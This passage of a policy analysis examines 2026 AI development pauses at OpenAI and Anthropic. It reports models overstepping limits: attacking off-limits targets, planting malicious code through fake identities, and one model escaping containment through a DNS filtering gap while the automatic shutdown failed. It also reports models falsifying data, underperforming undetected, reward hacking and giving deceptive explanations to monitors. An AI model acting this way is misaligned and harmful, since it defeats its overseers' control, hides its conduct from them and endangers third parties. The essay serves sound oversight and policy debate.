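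OpenAI met some of these conditions with another model, trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the model misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole task. It then restored access to a limited group, a step it could easily have reversed.

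A critique, *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomes these changes but doubts that they addressed the cause. One change helped the model remember its instructions during long tasks. But if the model remembers an instruction and still puts its goal first, better memory won't help much. The model may then pass tests built from its old failures but misbehave in a new way.

Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks this summer after incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved teams to security work and required each to meet set exit criteria before returning to its previous work. This is a good arrangement because it gives teams that want to return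 to their research a reason to finish the repairs. It would be better still if someone outside the company checked the criteria.

### The Astra decisions

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's decision | Condition for going ahead | Who judged | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Pause Astra work with weak controls | Each activity meets stricter security controls | OpenAI | The list of controls, but not whether the work met them |
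| August 28 | Restart a large training run | New safety and security requirements are in place | OpenAI | A description of the requirements |
| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The model itself and outside testers' results |
| September 25 | Pause training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Fixes validated and further adversarial testing done | OpenAI | An incident report and traces on public websites |
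| September 28 | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model stays within its authorization and reports its work properly | OpenAI | Little, since the public could not use the model |

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

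*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted before it was sure, as its framework required. But it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he wanted the model to be generally available and hoped the delay would be "not too long" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

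The company had also stopped some reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well) for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs were still paused and that safety research would move to the new, more secure environments first. The largest planned run would wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended. In remarks to TIME quoted by thezvi, Altman explained more bluntly that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

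Ten days later OpenAI restarted a large run, apparently the same one. It said on September 1 that it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but did not say what the smaller runs had shown. OpenAI may well have had the evidence it was waiting for, but outsiders could not tell how much it had, or whether it had come to give more weight to a secure training environment than to evidence about the model.

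**The September release.** By September 1 OpenAI was convinced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

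OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after first raising the alarm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after reading an internal report and hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published only a summary of the report because some details could help attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework its leaders were applying.

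Outside tests of Astra gave less reassuring results than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The UK's AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges on a simulated internet. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked off-limits targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included creating fake identities to get malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked off-limits targets in 2 of 500 runs.

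Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, so it might behave better when the targets are real. Such suspicion also weakens the evidence from tests in which Astra behaved well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its two highest reasoning settings, Astra remarked that it might be in a test in 41% and 51% of runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in such a short test were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

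Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Its reasoning was shorter and contained fewer signs of what it was doing, and when told to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because it was more likely to respect restrictions in the company's own tests. That is a reasonable argument if the tests are reliable, but monitoring is supposed to protect people when they aren't. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to clarify that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

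OpenAI paused training in late September after an internal research model escaped a restricted environment. On September 20, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

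The alert came well within the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August, but the stop took five times as long as the half hour staff have to dismiss an alert or pause the activity. This was still an improvement on July, when the company took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. A drill might have exposed the faulty shutdown before OpenAI ran a model that relied on it.

Five days after the escape, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It would not continue training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with further improvements to alignment. Starting again is expensive, but it avoids building on whatever behaviour the old model had learned. According to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards.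 The company would judge this itself, and it expected to pause again in future.

Outsiders could not inspect the training but could sometimes find traces of what the agents had done. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign that its website or databases had been affected.

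**GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra.** On September 28 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. The new version gave up less often than earlier models. Customers value persistence, but it also led the July agents to break into another company when they could not solve their test.

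By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. Under the framework OpenAI had used for GPT-6 Astra, that decision belonged to the company's leadership. Outsiders could now test the model, but they could not compare it with GPT-6.1, and Jain's statement had not given a numerical threshold. They therefore could not easily tell whether the newer model had improved enough or OpenAI had accepted more risk.

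### Why a developer may not wait

Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $1 billion, and that the extra safety work would halve a 1% chance of $500 billion in harm. The delay would reduce the expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. After subtracting the developer's cost, everyone together would be $1.5 billion better off in expectation.

But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business for example, waiting would save it $0.25 billion and cost it $1 billion, so a company that considers only its own finances will not wait. It would have to bear at least 40% of the harm for waiting to break even.

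Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the chance of a disaster. In this example, waiting is worthwhile for society as a whole once that chance exceeds 0.4%, but for the developer only once it exceeds 4%. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so a company under pressure to release can easily settle on an estimate that favors release.

Competition makes waiting less attractive still. The table varies the example with further invented figures.

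| Situation | Cost of waiting to the developer | Expected harm averted | Share of the harm it must bear to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 40% |
| A rival takes customers during the delay | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | 80% |
| The rival's model is dangerous too, so waiting averts half as much | $2 billion | $1.25 billion | 160%, so waiting never pays |
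| All developers wait | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 20% |

When a developer waits and a rival takes its customers, the rival gains part of what the developer loses, so society loses less than the developer does. Waiting can then be worthwhile for society even though no single company would choose it. Each developer loses less if all of them wait, but a company that bears only a tenth of the harm would still prefer to go ahead, so an agreement to wait would need some means of enforcement.

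The real costs are hard to see from outside. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face hack at $4 million to $15 million, which is tiny compared with the example. Lost time probably costs far more. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that a week after Astra's release, demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Meanwhile, the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that at least one rival, Meta, was not slowing down.

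OpenAI waited more than once, so the calculation omits some of its reasons for waiting. Its leaders and staff may care about harm to others even when the company would never bear the consequences. The company had also just had a very public failure, which made another one more damaging. Neither reason can be relied on to make another company wait.

### Changing the incentives

Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm. In the example, waiting would make financial sense only if the developer expected to pay at least $200 billion of the $500 billion. Few companies could pay that much, and once a bill is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has little reason to care how much larger it gets. Victims would also have to prove which model had harmed them. Liability is therefore likely to work better for harms like the break-ins of 2026 than for a catastrophe, unless the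 law also makes developers carry insurance or set money aside.

Developers would lose less by waiting if they shared common limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company would pause further scaling if its ability to oversee its models fell below an acceptable threshold. The Astra system card includes a similar promise but does not specify the limit. If developers published one limit and all kept to it, none would lose customers by stopping there, and outsiders would know when to expect a stop. Developers would first need a measure of oversight that a company could not easily adjust in its own favor.

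In August, Altman called for industry-wide safety standards and said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In September, he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be hard to reach. The leading companies have signed a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier, but Axios points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

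On September 4, three state lawmakers, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked the companies to go further and negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). The three, who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, proposed the pact because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. They do not see it as a replacement for legislation.

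A pact between competitors to hold back their products may be illegal. TechSpot reports that calls for slower development by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies would face less legal risk if a law set the limit or expressly allowed them to agree on one.

Amodei wants all AI companies to slow down so that safeguards can catch up, and to let outsiders evaluate their models. Slower progress would leave more time to study each model before the next one arrives, which would help with dangers that nobody has thought to set a limit for. But a slowdown is harder to enforce than a rule about one model, because someone would have to set a maximum pace and measure progress against it.

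Outside approval would give the decision to someone who does not lose revenue by waiting. In a BBC report carried by KBC, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the GPT-6.1 decision but wanted government-approved regulators to monitor and verify safety. In the same report, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent tests by bodies such as AISI "critical". Those tests are still voluntary, and so is the US government's review, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

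An approver would need more time than the three days Apollo had, as well as access to the internal reports that companies now keep private. The approver might also be too cautious, since the public would blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. Approval at release, as in the MONITOR Act, comes after the training and internal testing in which most of OpenAI's incidents happened.

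Stricter rules might hurt smaller companies most. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, warns that the cost of this monitoring could protect established developers from newer ones, but adds that the protections may still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). California could limit the problem by keeping the threshold in its current law, which requires safety frameworks only from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

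### The case against slowing down

A delay also withholds a model's benefits. Defenders could use Astra to find flaws in their own systems, and Altman argued in August that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was a bad strategy. If the danger is small, the company gives up these benefits to avoid a harm that probably would not have happened.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News. He sells the chips that developers train on, so a slowdown would cost him money, but TechSpot reports that he thinks laboratories that can't control their systems should shut down. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, thinks caution is warranted but the companies should manage the risks themselves. That position is harder to maintain after the summer's incidents, in which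 companies failed for weeks or months to notice what their own models were doing.

The argument about competition with China is more serious. President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and he intended to keep it that way. If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, the most capable models may come from developers that the US cannot regulate. The US would also have less advanced AI for its own defense.

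The argument is stronger for longer delays. Chinese models with published weights have been roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Astra's 27-day delay would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped, which it had not. Holding back a finished model gives up even less of the lead, because research can continue and competitors can't use distillation to copy a model they can't access. If only American companies halted training for a year, they could lose the lead altogether.

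An agreement with China would weaken the objection. Arab News reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety in the week of OpenAI's September pause. Sharing information doesn't commit either country to slowing down, but neither could trust the other to keep to a limit without it.

### Models that stay inside the company

In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that many employees considered too powerful to release safely. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release*. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some also wanted to stop training new models, while others believed the problems could be fixed.

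The sources had two main worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to earn its reward by getting around the rules, and the most advanced models were reportedly giving their human monitors deceptive explanations. Outsiders can't check these anonymous accounts because they can't use the models. But OpenAI's own documents make the worries plausible. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded the July agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

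These models are already doing valuable work. According to the Axios account, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company that withholds such a model gives up sales but still gets the research, so it has much less reason to stop using the model than to delay its release. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

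Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic is right about internal use. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack and the one that escaped on September 20 were both internal research models. Internal use also means fewer outsiders can notice a problem.

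Anthropic's pause of November 30 applies to the general release of new advanced models, so it deals with only part of the danger. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them widely as coding agents, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wide internal use. Outside testers could take part in such checks, so that someone without a stake in the research must also agree before a company uses a model internally.
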